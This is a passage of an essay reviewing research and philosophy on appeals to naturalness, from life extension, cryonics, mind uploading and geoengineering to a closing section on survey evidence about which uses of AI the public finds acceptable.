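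These comparisons don't show how much unnaturalness would matter among people who agreed about the economy, safety and access. People who dislike the idea of living to 120 may agree with any criticism of it that an interviewer reads out. Religion doesn't explain views of much longer lives well, since Pew Research Center found that those views were related only weakly, if at all, to belief in God and attendance at services.

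Many people who reject a very long life may be imagining a long period of frailty. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, found that people were far more willing to live longer if guaranteed good health. *Bridging expectations and science* reports that 65.3 percent preferred to live no longer than 85 years without that guarantee, while with it 79.7 percent wanted to live past 120 and 53.1 percent chose to live indefinitely.

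A healthy life of 150 years would be no more natural than a frail one, so unnaturalness cannot explain this difference. But people were saying what they wanted for themselves, not what they thought was right. Someone might want to live indefinitely and still think it would be bad for society if everybody did.

A guarantee of health does not have the same effect everywhere. In *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 2,003 adults in Singapore how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever. About 65 percent chose an age between 60 and 90, and only about 8 percent wanted to live past 120. The researchers suggest that culture shapes the answer, though the two surveys also offered different ranges of ages to choose from.

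The Singapore survey also asked about taking existing diabetes drugs to stay healthy, and about a third of participants were willing to do so. Belief that the drugs would work was by far the strongest predictor of willingness (0.53, where zero means no relationship). Perceived health risks (-0.14) and moral concerns (-0.05) were weaker predictors. However, participants had just read that the drugs were safe for most people, and the description avoided mentioning longer life. The survey also asked about moral concerns in general, not about unnaturalness.

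Rosenthal and colleagues describe an Australian survey of 605 adults in which people who saw life extension as unnatural were less willing to take a pill for it. So were people who worried about harm to themselves or to society, and people with other moral concerns. This suggests that unnaturalness is one of several reasons for reluctance.

### Overpopulation and freezing the dead

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished British survey in which 198 people chose between more lives and longer ones. Sixty-nine percent preferred a world of 2 million people living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75. The preference for fewer, longer lives began to weaken when the longer lifespan reached about 150 years, and only 52 percent chose the smaller population when its members would live for 200.

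Most of these people preferred 100-year lives to 75-year lives even if that meant tens of millions fewer lives, so they did not seem to value a normal lifespan above all else. They may have hesitated beyond 150 years because such lives felt unnatural or because they saw less value in the extra years, but their choices between populations do not show which.

In *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) report a 2025 survey of 249 Swiss adults about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. If professionals carried out the procedure to high medical standards, 86.7 percent regarded it as a matter of personal choice and 13.3 percent as a violation of common decency. Only 16.4 percent wanted it to be illegal.

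All four researchers had ties to organisations that work on cryonics, and their survey introduced cryonics as experimental emergency medicine. The survey's two options also left out the common position that something can be unnatural and adults should still be free to choose it. So tolerance of a practice is weak evidence that people see nothing wrong with it.

### Uploading a mind

An uploaded mind would go further still and leave the body behind. In this imaginary technology, a computer runs a copy of a person's brain. The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues have studied how people judge it, beginning with a series of studies published in 2018, *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*

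In the later version of the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his nerve cells one by one and copy their functions to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rate, among other things, whether he acted in a morally correct way.

Several ordinary objections do not apply to the story. The scientist experiments only on himself, so he has consented. The procedure works, and a single upload does little to increase inequality or overpopulation. Disapproval must therefore come mostly from something else, such as the death of the body or a sense that the act is impure.

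People who cared more about moral purity, or who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, approved less of mind uploading. The link with sexual disgust is surprising because nothing sexual happens in the story. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo suggests that digital people could not have children in the usual way and might instead multiply by copying themselves, which would make sex unnecessary. Researchers could test this by varying whether the uploaded person can still have children.

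People who were more familiar with science fiction approved more of mind upload, and older people disapproved more than younger ones. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* quotes the researchers' conclusion that early exposure to such ideas through books and films is an important factor. Familiarity has also been used to explain the acceptance of IVF, but nobody has uploaded a mind, so stories could make the idea familiar without any evidence that it is safe. The link with science fiction may also exist because people who already like the idea of leaving their bodies are drawn to the genre. The researchers ruled out personality and several other differences between people, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

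Approval also varies with beliefs about death. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) asked 1,007 people to rate their approval of the scientist's decision from 1 to 7. The average was 4.58 among those who believed the soul or conscious personality ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed it survives. People who felt their lives mattered in the wider universe also approved slightly less (correlation -0.19). The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance and call them exploratory.

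In the group's earlier work, people who were more anxious about death approved more of uploading. More religious people approved of it less in an American sample, but not in a Finnish one.

None of these findings isolates unnaturalness. Concern about purity comes closest because it is related to aversion to tampering with nature, but people can also value purity for religious or sexual reasons. Someone who thinks the computer contains only a copy of the scientist will conclude that he killed himself, and may condemn his decision for that reason alone. Asking participants whether they believe he survived would help separate this objection from a dislike of the unnatural.

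## Whether these heuristics are errors or useful guidance

Some people condemn mind uploading even in a story where the procedure works and the only person at risk has consented. Whether they are mistaken depends on whether, and why, unnaturalness counts against something. One answer is that it never does. Other answers are that unnaturalness is a sign of danger, that people rightly value what nobody has designed, and that talk of "playing God" is a warning against overconfidence.

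### Mill's dilemma

The philosopher John Stuart Mill's essay *On Nature*, published in 1874, the year after his death, makes the classic case for giving naturalness no moral weight. Mill wrote that "nature" can mean everything that exists and happens, or only what happens without deliberate human action. He argued that "follow nature" is bad advice in either sense.

If nature is everything that happens, nobody can avoid following it, so advice to follow nature is empty. A ship floats by the same laws as a fallen tree. Mill thought people were confusing this advice with the good advice to study nature. Someone crossing a narrow bridge without a parapet obeys the law of gravity whether or not they fall, but they should pay attention to the laws of balance to avoid falling.

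If nature is only what happens without people, everything useful they do breaks the rule that they should follow nature. Digging, ploughing, building and wearing clothes all change the natural course of events. People admire bridges, drained marshes and lightning rods, and Mill thought that anyone who praises these admits that nature should be improved.

Mill added that imitating nature would be wicked, because storms, hunger and disease kill people every day, and courts would hang a person who did the same. Some believers replied that such disasters serve good ends. Mill answered that nobody thinks it right to start a plague for those ends, so nature would still be no model for human conduct.

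Mill also discussed an older form of the complaint about playing God. He suggested that each new attempt to control nature had at first seemed likely to offend the gods, until people found that no punishment followed. He thought that by his own time, people who already wanted to find fault with an invention merely added the charge of defeating God's plans to their other objections. Waytz and Young acknowledged that the people they surveyed might have done the same.

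The dilemma is a strong argument against imitating nature, but few critics of new technologies want to do that. They want people to leave some of nature alone. A person can wear clothes and take antibiotics and still think there should be limits, especially if naturalness is a matter of degree, as Birnbacher and Kaebnick hold.

Preston (2011), in *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable*, describes an objection of this kind to geoengineering. In the almost 4.6 billion years between the Earth's formation and the appearance of the first toolmaking humans, about 2 million years ago, processes that nobody directed produced everything environmentalists value. Many environmental philosophers, including some who think nature matters only because of its value to humans, conclude that people should leave the largest of these processes mostly alone. Preston calls this a presumption and considers whether it should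 give way if geoengineering were the lesser of two evils.

Intention matters here as well as scale. Greenhouse gases have already changed the climate, but by accident. If people cooled the climate on purpose, it would be something they had made and would have to keep managing. Preston quotes the geoengineering researcher David Keith, who compared this to living in a zoo as both the animals and the keepers.

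Mill also objected that people who revere only parts of the natural order choose the parts that suit them. A defender of selective respect for nature has to explain why the climate deserves protection and smallpox does not, since nobody designed either. The explanation might be that all life depends on the climate. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't support an objection to synthetic vitamins.

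### Naturalness as a sign of safety

Even if naturalness has no moral weight, it may be a useful proxy. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, found some truth in the idea that nature knows best, at least about the human body. Evolution has produced organs more complex than anything engineers have built, and people who interfere with systems they barely understand often make them worse. Even medicine, which mostly tries to repair the body, can do harm, and Bostrom and Sandberg cite estimates that it causes 2 to 4 percent of deaths in the United States.

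They therefore suggest asking why people have not already evolved any proposed enhancement if it would be such an improvement. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can answer it, the proposal may well have a hidden drawback.

Some human traits evolved under conditions that no longer hold. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, a heavy demand on hunter-gatherers, who were often short of food. A treatment that increased mental energy but burned more calories might have been harmful then and could be welcome now.

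Evolution favours whatever helps people survive and reproduce, which is not always what makes their lives go well. People can also have tools that were not available to evolution. In either case, someone could improve on the body in a particular respect without being a better designer than evolution. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could convert a BMW into a device for collecting rain.

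The case for drugs that keep people awake is weaker, because scientists do not fully understand what sleep is for. If sleep does more than save energy, people who use a drug to sleep less may lose benefits that eating more cannot replace.

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk and probability, and his colleagues based a different argument on long survival in a 2014 paper about genetically modified crops. Life has gone through an enormous number of small variations over billions of years, most of them local, and has not collapsed. They took this as evidence that natural variation rarely causes global ruin. An engineered crop that farmers plant worldwide within a few years has no such record, so they thought its makers should have to show that it could not cause such ruin.

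This record is evidence about global ruin but provides little evidence about ordinary harm. For example, people smoked tobacco for centuries before doctors proved that it causes cancer. The record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe it if life had collapsed.

A more general objection is that a thing's origin does not itself cause harm. *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?* (Douglas, Powell and Savulescu, 2013) argued that the risk from an organism depends on how it interacts with other organisms and its surroundings. For example, a descendant of the anthrax bacterium is far more dangerous than an artificial copy of a harmless microbe that ferments milk.

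They also found it more plausible that artificial organisms would be less risky on average, because predators and parasites usually become good at exploiting their victims only after evolving alongside them for a long time. The argument they considered for greater risk was that native species would have no defences against something so unfamiliar.

Douglas and colleagues are right about what causes harm, but a person deciding whether to eat something often does not know how it will affect the body. Until somebody finds out, its origin may be one of the few clues available.

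### How test results replace the label

An example with invented figures shows how much such a clue can change a risk estimate. Suppose a regulator has records of many food additives, half of them new and artificial and half natural and long used. Of the new, artificial ones, 10 percent turned out to be harmful, compared with 2 percent of the natural ones, so 6 percent of all the additives were harmful. A regulator who knows nothing about the next additive should put its risk at 6 percent, and should raise this to 10 percent on learning that it is new and artificial.

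The regulator then runs a laboratory test that catches 95 percent of harmful additives and wrongly fails 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 new, artificial additives, 100 are harmful, and 5 of these pass. The other 900 are safe, and 855 of these pass. So 5 of the 860 that pass are harmful, or about 0.6 percent. The same calculation for the natural additives gives about 0.1 percent.

| What the regulator knows | Risk if new and artificial | Risk if natural and long used |
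|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 10% | 2% |
| It passed one test | 0.58% | 0.11% |
| It passed two independent tests | 0.03% | 0.006% |

Before any test, additives labeled artificial are 8 percentage points more likely to be harmful than those labeled natural. Among additives that pass one test, the difference is less than half a point, and after two it hardly matters. The artificial additives are still about five times as likely to be harmful, because an imperfect test never makes the label completely irrelevant, but the risk is now tiny for both groups.

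A measurement of whatever causes the harm can make the label completely redundant. Suppose that an additive's risk depends only on how much of a certain toxin it contains, and that the laboratory measures this amount exactly. Then

P(harm | amount of toxin, artificial) = P(harm | amount of toxin, natural)

where P means probability and the vertical bar means "given". Anyone who accepts the measurement but still thinks the artificial additive is riskier is making a mistake.

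All this assumes that the tests can detect the harm. If an additive causes a disease after thirty years and the test lasts ninety days, harmful and harmless additives will both pass. A long history of safe use would then still be some evidence of safety, which is the sensible part of Taleb's argument. But this is a reason to trust things with a long record, whether or not they are natural. People have taken aspirin for more than a century, while a plant extract that a company discovered last year has no record.

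### Reactions that may express a value

Safety tests would not satisfy everyone who objects to cloning. If Kass was right that revulsion can contain wisdom, people may be justified in condemning cloning even if they cannot explain why it is wrong.

People have felt just as much revulsion at things that few would now condemn, such as interracial marriage, so nobody can tell from the feeling alone whether it is wisdom or prejudice. Mill complained that people measure guilt by the strength of their own dislike, and that mere differences of taste have therefore caused as much moral horror as terrible crimes.

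Kass's defenders can reply that a quick reaction may rest on earlier thought. Someone who decided long ago that children are not products may recoil from cloning without going through the reasons again, much as an experienced driver brakes without deliberating. Supporters of new technologies have intuitions too, for example about how much individual freedom matters compared with equality. Kass also gave reasons, such as that cloning would confuse family relationships. But people can examine those reasons themselves, so they don't have to take the repugnance on trust.

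Sandel, the critic of emissions trading, tries to identify the value. He thinks people should regard their talents and children as gifts partly beyond anyone's control. *Playing God* (Simons, 2022) quotes his warning that genetic engineering could change people's humility, responsibility and solidarity if it made them stop seeing these as gifts. Parents who cannot choose a child's traits learn to accept what they did not ask for. If they could choose, others might blame them for choosing badly. People who see their talents as luck have a reason to share the rewards with the less lucky.

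Douglas and colleagues doubt that using a particular technique means having a particular attitude. A scientist who creates an artificial organism to make a medicine need not be arrogant, while one who modifies an existing organism may be. Sandel could answer that he is worried about what a whole society comes to expect, whatever any one scientist's motives. The reply is fair, but it makes part of his argument a prediction about how attitudes will change, which may be wrong.

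The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was concerned with who chooses a person's genes, rather than with the genes themselves. He argued that people whose genes were designed by others might no longer see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives, or as the equals of the generation before them. A child who inherited exactly the same genes by chance would not have this problem.

Critics can point out that parents already shape their children through schooling, diet and religion, and that nobody chooses their own genes. A defender of Habermas can answer that teenagers can challenge and reject the way they were raised, but not the genes they were given. The defender still has to show that genetically designed children would feel less free. Proof that the procedure was medically safe would not settle that question.

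### "Playing God" as a warning against overconfidence

Douglas and colleagues found at least three complaints behind the phrase "playing God". Some people mean literally that scientists are taking over a role that belongs to God. Others mean that scientists are being arrogant, or that they may upset systems they do not understand. The last two complaints make sense to people who do not believe in God.

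The philosopher Moti Mizrahi developed the "playing God" complaint into questions that people can investigate. In the traditional view, God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and so would never lose control of a technology, fail to foresee its effects or misuse it. Humans can do all three, so Mizrahi asks whether a technology could get out of control or have unforeseen consequences, and whether people could abuse it.

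Dreiman and Green (2025), in *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, apply these questions to a proposal for cooling the planet. Aircraft would release sulphur about 20 kilometres up, where it would reflect some sunlight into space, starting with about 100,000 tons in the first year and increasing the amount steadily over 15 years. The scientists who proposed this calculated that it would halve the rate of warming.

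People could lose control of the scheme if a war or a pandemic stopped the flights. The greenhouse gases would still be in the atmosphere, and the warming that the sulphur had masked could arrive quickly, an effect called termination shock. Some researchers reply that a programme could stop suddenly without this effect if it had cooled the planet by only a few tenths of a degree.

The sulphur could also have unforeseen effects. Climate models suggest that it would reduce ozone in some regions and increase ozone in others, and one study found a possible risk of drought in tropical parts of Africa. Scientists know little about how the sulphur would affect ecosystems.

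One country could abuse the technology by cooling the planet without asking the others, or by trying to weaponize it. The prospect of cheap cooling might also make governments less willing to cut emissions.

Dreiman and Green see a strong case against using the technology until people can control it, understand it and use it well. They treat this as a reason for better rules rather than a permanent ban. They would require anyone planning such a project to explain how it would benefit people and to promise to compensate those it harmed. They also want funders to set aside 5 percent of the research budget for independent work on the technology's ethical, legal and social effects, and governments to speed up public debate and democratic decisions. The promise of compensation and the independent research look more useful than the explanation of benefits, because a government with bad intentions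 could easily write one.

Dreiman and Green admit that people could answer yes to Mizrahi's questions for many, if not all, technologies. Simons adds that it is unclear how much power, knowledge or goodness would be enough. The questions are therefore more useful for working out how badly something could go wrong, and how to prevent it, than for deciding what counts as playing God.

The same questions apply to leaving things as they are. Greenhouse gases are already changing the climate in ways nobody fully controls or understands. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) makes a similar point about strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid any step that creates a risk of harm until it is shown to be safe. Precautions create risks too, so the principle forbids both acting and not acting. It seems to give guidance only to people who overlook some of the risks, and people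 who assume nature is safe easily overlook the risks of leaving it alone.

Simons doubts that the complaint about playing God is only about a lack of knowledge. He argues that it often concerns boundaries that no amount of information could settle. For example, dying is gradual and biology provides no exact moment of death, but a society must still decide when the law stops protecting someone and when the funeral can take place. The boundaries between persons and things, and between the natural and the artificial, are similar. He suggests that people who accuse scientists of playing God mean that the scientists have crossed or erased one of these boundaries, which societies have traditionally relied on religion to uphold.

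This offers a reply to Mill. Even if there is no sharp line between the natural and the artificial, people may still need the distinction, just as they need one between the living and the dead. They also can't always name a purpose for keeping such distinctions. For example, most people think it right to bury a dead person respectfully even if no relatives are left to care. Simons expects people to change such views much as they convert to a religion or come to love a painting, through experiences and stories more than through proof.

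But a society that needs some boundaries may not need the one between nature and culture. Simons accepts that people can criticise one distinction by appealing to another, for instance if protecting this boundary harms persons. He also mentions anthropologists who describe societies in which it is irrelevant. He does not consider arguments about playing God decisive, and his theory is better at explaining why they persist despite so many refutations than at showing that anyone should accept them.

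### The reversal test

People may also defend nature because they are attached to the way things are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a study in which California electricity customers, some with much more reliable service than others, chose between six combinations of reliability and price. Among those with the more reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 percent wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with the less reliable service, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.8 percent wanted the more reliable one.

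Bostrom and Ord suggest that this bias may partly explain the preference for what is natural. Their main example is a safe and affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. The test has five steps:

1. Someone judges that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall, perhaps because people would become bored more easily or invent worse weapons.
2. Ask whether it would be better to lower everyone's intelligence. Hardly anyone will say yes.
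3. Point out what these two answers imply, which is that the present level is better than one slightly higher or slightly lower.
4. Ask for a reason to believe this. Intelligence could have many possible levels, and few of them can be the best in their neighbourhood, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them.
5. If the person has no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

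Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer things as they are. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings and would gain little in return. The human heart may have already evolved to its best size. The possible harms of an uncertain change may also outweigh its possible benefits, though Bostrom and Ord point out that the unexpected effects of greater intelligence could be good as well as bad.

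Because such reasons are hard to weigh, Bostrom and Ord add a second thought experiment, the double reversal test. A poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors can offer a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and most people would accept it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before the disaster. It would be absurd to put poison back into the water to prevent this. They argue that if the higher intelligence is good in this case, it would also have been good to use the therapy without any poison.

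This is a strong argument about consequences. But someone who objects to interfering with human nature can accept each step without being committed to altering healthy people, because the therapy made up for an injury and leaving the water clean does not interfere with anyone. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the two cases may differ in ways unrelated to consequences, but they mostly leave such objections aside.

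The reversal test also cannot show that every objection to greater control over nature is a bias. Sandel seems to think that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, so he would welcome less, and Bostrom and Ord say that his view may pass the test. They also concede that the test gives a less definite answer about very large changes. It works only for things that people can increase or decrease, so it is hard to use on an objection to cloning, because cloning a sheep has no opposite.

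In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argued that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they missed a way for the people it targets to meet the burden of proof. Even someone who cannot meet it may have a good reason that they cannot yet put into words. Failing the test therefore gives reason to suspect bias but does not prove it.

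The test can still reveal a gap in an argument. The US President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, worried that a much longer life might lose some of its worth. Its members wondered whether people had already extended life too far, but said they did not consider the current average lifespan ideal and would not want to shorten it. Bostrom and Ord reply that anyone who thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse needs to explain why the present length is best.

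### When risks and benefits are equal

One way to test what lies behind an objection is to suppose that the natural and artificial options have the same risks and benefits, and that everyone knows this. If the objection disappears, naturalness was a proxy for those risks and benefits. If it remains, it expresses either a value or a bias, and data alone cannot show which.

The person has to accept the supposition, which is difficult. People may say that they would object whatever the consequences while still imagining harm, as the dispute over genetically modified food showed. They also need to agree on what counts as a harm. Habermas would not accept that two equally healthy children are equally well off if one of them feels like somebody else's project. If scientists could guarantee that designed children would feel as free as anyone else, and this satisfied him, his concern with unchosen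 genes would be a proxy for a concern with freedom.

Where natural things are usually safer, people who care only about safety and people who value nature for itself will often give the same verdicts, so neither a psychologist nor a learned value model could distinguish the two groups by those verdicts alone. The groups disagree only in unusual cases, such as when a natural and a synthetic vitamin are chemically identical.

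Two shoppers may refuse a synthetic vitamin that is chemically identical to the natural one for different reasons. One has thought about it and prefers to live on things that come from plants, much as other people like handmade furniture. The other agrees that the pills are the same, can give no reason for refusing and wishes the feeling would go away. Barbara Fried's test for telling a principle from a heuristic might distinguish the two shoppers, but further chemical tests would not. Mill would say that even the first shopper is wrong if she thinks her preference is a moral one, and that is a disagreement about what is worth valuing.

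If a preference for naturalness is a value, people still have to weigh it against other values. A shopper who prefers natural vitamins pays for them herself, but a government that bans a safe and useful crop because it seems unnatural also burdens people who do not share that value and people who need the food.

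## How people judge uses of AI

People readily accept some uses of AI and reject others, though all are artificial. Whether a use seems unnatural helps predict whether they accept it. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 things that people or organizations might do with AI systems or to them.

### A survey of 100 uses and treatments

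The sample matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Forty of the items were personal uses, such as relying on AI for dietary advice, and forty were uses by organizations, such as letting AI decide criminal sentences. The other twenty were about how people treat AI systems, such as thanking an assistant or deleting one that asks not to be "killed".

Each participant saw 12 randomly selected items and first said how much experience they had with each. They then ticked any of five statements that applied to the item: it was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural, or reduced accountability. Finally, they rated how acceptable the item was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). About 70 people rated each item. The researchers had tested 12 candidate qualities in a pilot study and kept the five that best predicted acceptability.

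For each item, Eriksson and colleagues calculated its average acceptability and the share of people who ticked each quality. They then looked for an equation that would predict acceptability from those shares. To test it, they fitted the equation to 99 items and predicted the acceptability of the one left out, repeating this for every item. The predictions accounted for 91.4 percent of the variance in acceptability between items.

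When the researchers used only risk and benefit, the figure was 69.6 percent. Including dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability improved the prediction considerably, but the comparison drops all three at once, so it does not show how much unnaturalness contributes.

The figures also describe averages, which are much easier to predict than one person's opinion. Differences between items accounted for only 36.7 percent of the variation in individual ratings, so knowing every item's average would still leave most of that variation unexplained.

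Separate equations for the three kinds of item give a better idea of the part that unnaturalness plays:

| Quality | Personal uses | Organizational uses | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnaturalness | -1.59 | -2.62 | -2.74 |
| Dishonesty | -1.16 | -2.27 | -2.73 |
| Risk | -1.04 | -1.64 | -2.01 |
| Reduced accountability | -0.11 | -0.99 | -0.81 |
| Benefit | 2.72 | 1.05 | 0.26 |

Each number is the predicted change in acceptability if the share of people who ticked the quality rose from 0% to 100% while the other four shares stayed the same. So if 10 percentage points more people called a personal use unnatural, its predicted acceptability would be about 0.16 points lower. For an organizational use or a treatment of AI, it would be 0.26 or 0.27 points lower.

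Unnaturalness, risk and dishonesty were statistically significant in all three equations. Benefit was significant only for personal uses, and reduced accountability only for organizational ones. The equation for the treatment of AI is the least certain because it is based on 20 items.

### What seems unnatural about a machine

The items that most people called unnatural were mainly about love, birth, death and the body. A romantic relationship with an AI robot was called unnatural most often, by 97 percent of people, and had an average acceptability of 1.89. Creating an AI version of oneself to interact with others after death followed at 92 percent, with an average acceptability of 2.42.

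| Use of AI | Unnatural | Risky | Beneficial | Acceptability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance with an AI robot | 97% | 42% | 11% | 1.89 |
| AI version of oneself after death | 92% | 30% | 20% | 2.42 |
| Romance with an AI by voice or text | 91% | 46% | 23% | 2.11 |
| Spiritual guidance | 73% | 33% | 27% | 3.03 |
| Merging with AI to enhance one's mind | 64% | 57% | 28% | 2.70 |
| Emotional support in a crisis | 58% | 37% | 62% | 4.25 |
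| Merging with AI to regain lost physical abilities | 44% | 38% | 63% | 4.36 |
| Medical advice with no human professional | 23% | 88% | 23% | 2.98 |
| Managing personal finances | 7% | 79% | 44% | 4.25 |

Participants cannot have meant only that these things were man-made, because software that manages money is as artificial as software that flirts. They seem to have had in mind a proper order in which people love, mourn and raise children with other people.

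Other answers suggest that people also used "unnatural" in other senses. Sixty-five percent called it unnatural for a business to make employees treat AI systems with professional courtesy, perhaps because the idea struck them as odd, yet they found it mildly acceptable (4.45). Sixty-four percent called it unnatural to let AI decide when to launch conventional missiles. Nature seems to have little to do with that judgment, or with judgments of the military drones that Waytz and Young asked about. The survey did not define "unnatural", so respondents may have meant any of the senses that Siipi and others distinguish.

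A comparison of two personal uses shows how much seeming unnatural can matter. Equal shares of people saw a benefit in romance with an AI by voice or text and in taking medical advice from AI alone. Almost twice as many thought the medical advice risky, but people still rated it 0.87 points more acceptable. By the equation for personal uses, the romance should gain 0.44 points for its lower risk, lose 0.20 for seeming more dishonest, and lose 1.08 for seeming more unnatural. The last loss is large enough to put the romance behind the medical advice.

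Unnaturalness matters less in the two cases of merging with AI. People rated merging to restore lost physical abilities 1.66 points higher than merging to enhance the mind. This gap resembles the one between editing embryos to prevent disease and editing them for intelligence. The difference in perceived benefit accounts for about 0.95 points of the gap, and the difference in unnaturalness accounts for about 0.32.

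### Whether unnaturalness is a separate concern

Eriksson and colleagues describe the five qualities as relatively independent, and argue that people might reject a safe and beneficial use just because it seems unnatural. Across the 100 items, unnaturalness was almost uncorrelated with reduced accountability (-0.01) and only weakly correlated with dishonesty (0.10) and risk (0.18).

The correlation between unnaturalness and benefit, however, was -0.62, the strongest between any two of the qualities. The uses that people call unnatural are largely the ones they see little benefit in. They may deny that a robot lover benefits anyone because the idea repels them, as the affect heuristic would predict. Or they may first see no benefit and then call it "unnatural" to express disapproval. The equation can estimate the effect of each quality with the other held constant, but only by relying on the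 fairly few items that people rated as both unnatural and beneficial, or as neither.

Among the items with an average below the neutral score of 4, only one was considered beneficial by a majority (53 percent) and unnatural by a majority (58 percent). This was an AI robot that gives classroom lectures in place of a human teacher. Its average of 3.72 was only slightly below neutral, and 37 percent also called it risky and 48 percent thought it reduced accountability. The survey therefore contains no clear example of a use that people rejected only because it was unnatural.

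The same people ticked the qualities and then rated acceptability, so someone who already disapproved of an item could have ticked several faults and given it a low score to match. Waytz and Young avoided this problem in their first study by having separate groups give the two ratings.

Eriksson and colleagues tried to correct for this problem after collecting the answers. For each item, they split people into those who found it acceptable and those who found it unacceptable, calculated the share of each group that had ticked each quality, and averaged the two shares. This kept an item from scoring high on unnaturalness merely because it had many opponents. The two groups agreed moderately about which items were more unnatural (a correlation of 0.55) but hardly at all about which were more beneficial (0.20).

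With these stricter measures, the five qualities explained 46.6 percent of the variance, about half the original figure. Eriksson and colleagues present this as confirmation, though it falls just short of the 50 percent threshold they had set in advance for their main test.

The lower figure may be too pessimistic. If people reject a use because they find it unnatural, sorting them by their verdict removes part of a real effect. Also, very few people accept romance with a robot, so the share for that group depends on a handful of answers. Still, the agreement between people who accept a use and people who reject it is the best evidence in the survey that "unnatural" does more than express disapproval, because those who accept a use have no reason to find fault with it.

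### Experience with AI

People with more experience of a particular use tended to find it less unnatural, risky and dishonest, and more beneficial and acceptable. The median correlation between experience and acceptability was 0.34 for personal uses, 0.21 for organizational uses and 0.22 for treatments of AI. On average, the five qualities accounted for 43.9 percent of this relationship.

In the 2026 journal version of the study, Eriksson and colleagues call experience a "key psychological mechanism for attitude change". But they questioned each participant only once, so they did not observe any change in attitudes. A person who finds AI companions unnatural is unlikely to try one, and that alone would produce the correlation. Adjusting for the five qualities does not rule this out, because seeing a use as natural and beneficial could as easily be the reason for trying it as the result.

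Organizational uses partly test whether choice explains the relationship, since people often have no say in whether a company answers their call with AI. The relationship is weaker for these uses but still present, as we would expect if choice explains some of it. The test is only partial because people have some control over where they work and which companies they deal with, and those who like AI may also notice it more.

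Research on what people know about AI is another reason for caution. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found across several countries and six further studies that people who understood AI less were typically more open to using it because it seemed magical to them. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* describes a similar result for people who understand how the systems make pictures.

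Using AI is different from understanding it, so neither finding contradicts the survey. But the findings make it unsafe to assume that AI, like IVF, will win acceptance as it becomes familiar. An experiment could settle part of the question by randomly assigning people to use an unfamiliar kind of AI for some weeks and asking them before and after how natural it seems.

### Opposition that evidence might not change

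A low acceptability score for a use of AI does not show whether the person would accept it if it turned out well. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues examined this in the four studies of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about AI the questions on consequences, quantity and universality that Scott and colleagues had asked about modified food.

The researchers first analyzed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that moral language about AI was about as common as moral language about genetically modified organisms and vaccines. According to a summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, the analysis covered 69,890 headlines, and moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. However, headlines reflect what journalists choose to describe in moral terms, and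 a headline about students cheating with a chatbot doesn't necessarily express opposition to chatbots.

In the surveys of representative samples of Americans, between 6 and 44 percent of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the use, so no use faced majority opposition. By comparison, Scott and colleagues had found that a majority opposed genetically modifying plants and animals.

Most people who opposed a use of AI said that their view would not change if it proved beneficial. They also tended to say that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it would be wrong even where everyone accepted it. These people may still be a small share of everyone asked. If 6 percent oppose a use, those who would not change their view might be as few as one person in thirty, and even for the least popular use they cannot exceed 44 percent. Michael Inzlicht, who supervises Oldemburgo de Mello,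 stresses in his introduction to her essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that the people who moralize AI are a minority, even if they are loud.

Whether opponents of AI consider its risks and benefits also depends on the use. In an earlier, two-study version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents of AI art, AI companionship and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but most opponents of chatbots, the fourth use, did not.

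The doubts that Royzman and his colleagues raised about modified food also apply here. People who say that no benefit would change their minds may still be picturing harm. Researchers can address this by describing an AI system that performs better than a person and seeing who still objects. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports on work by Simon Friis and James Riley, who separated resistance based on performance from resistance based on principle and found that only a small subset of occupations was morally off-limits to AI.

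### From answers to behaviour

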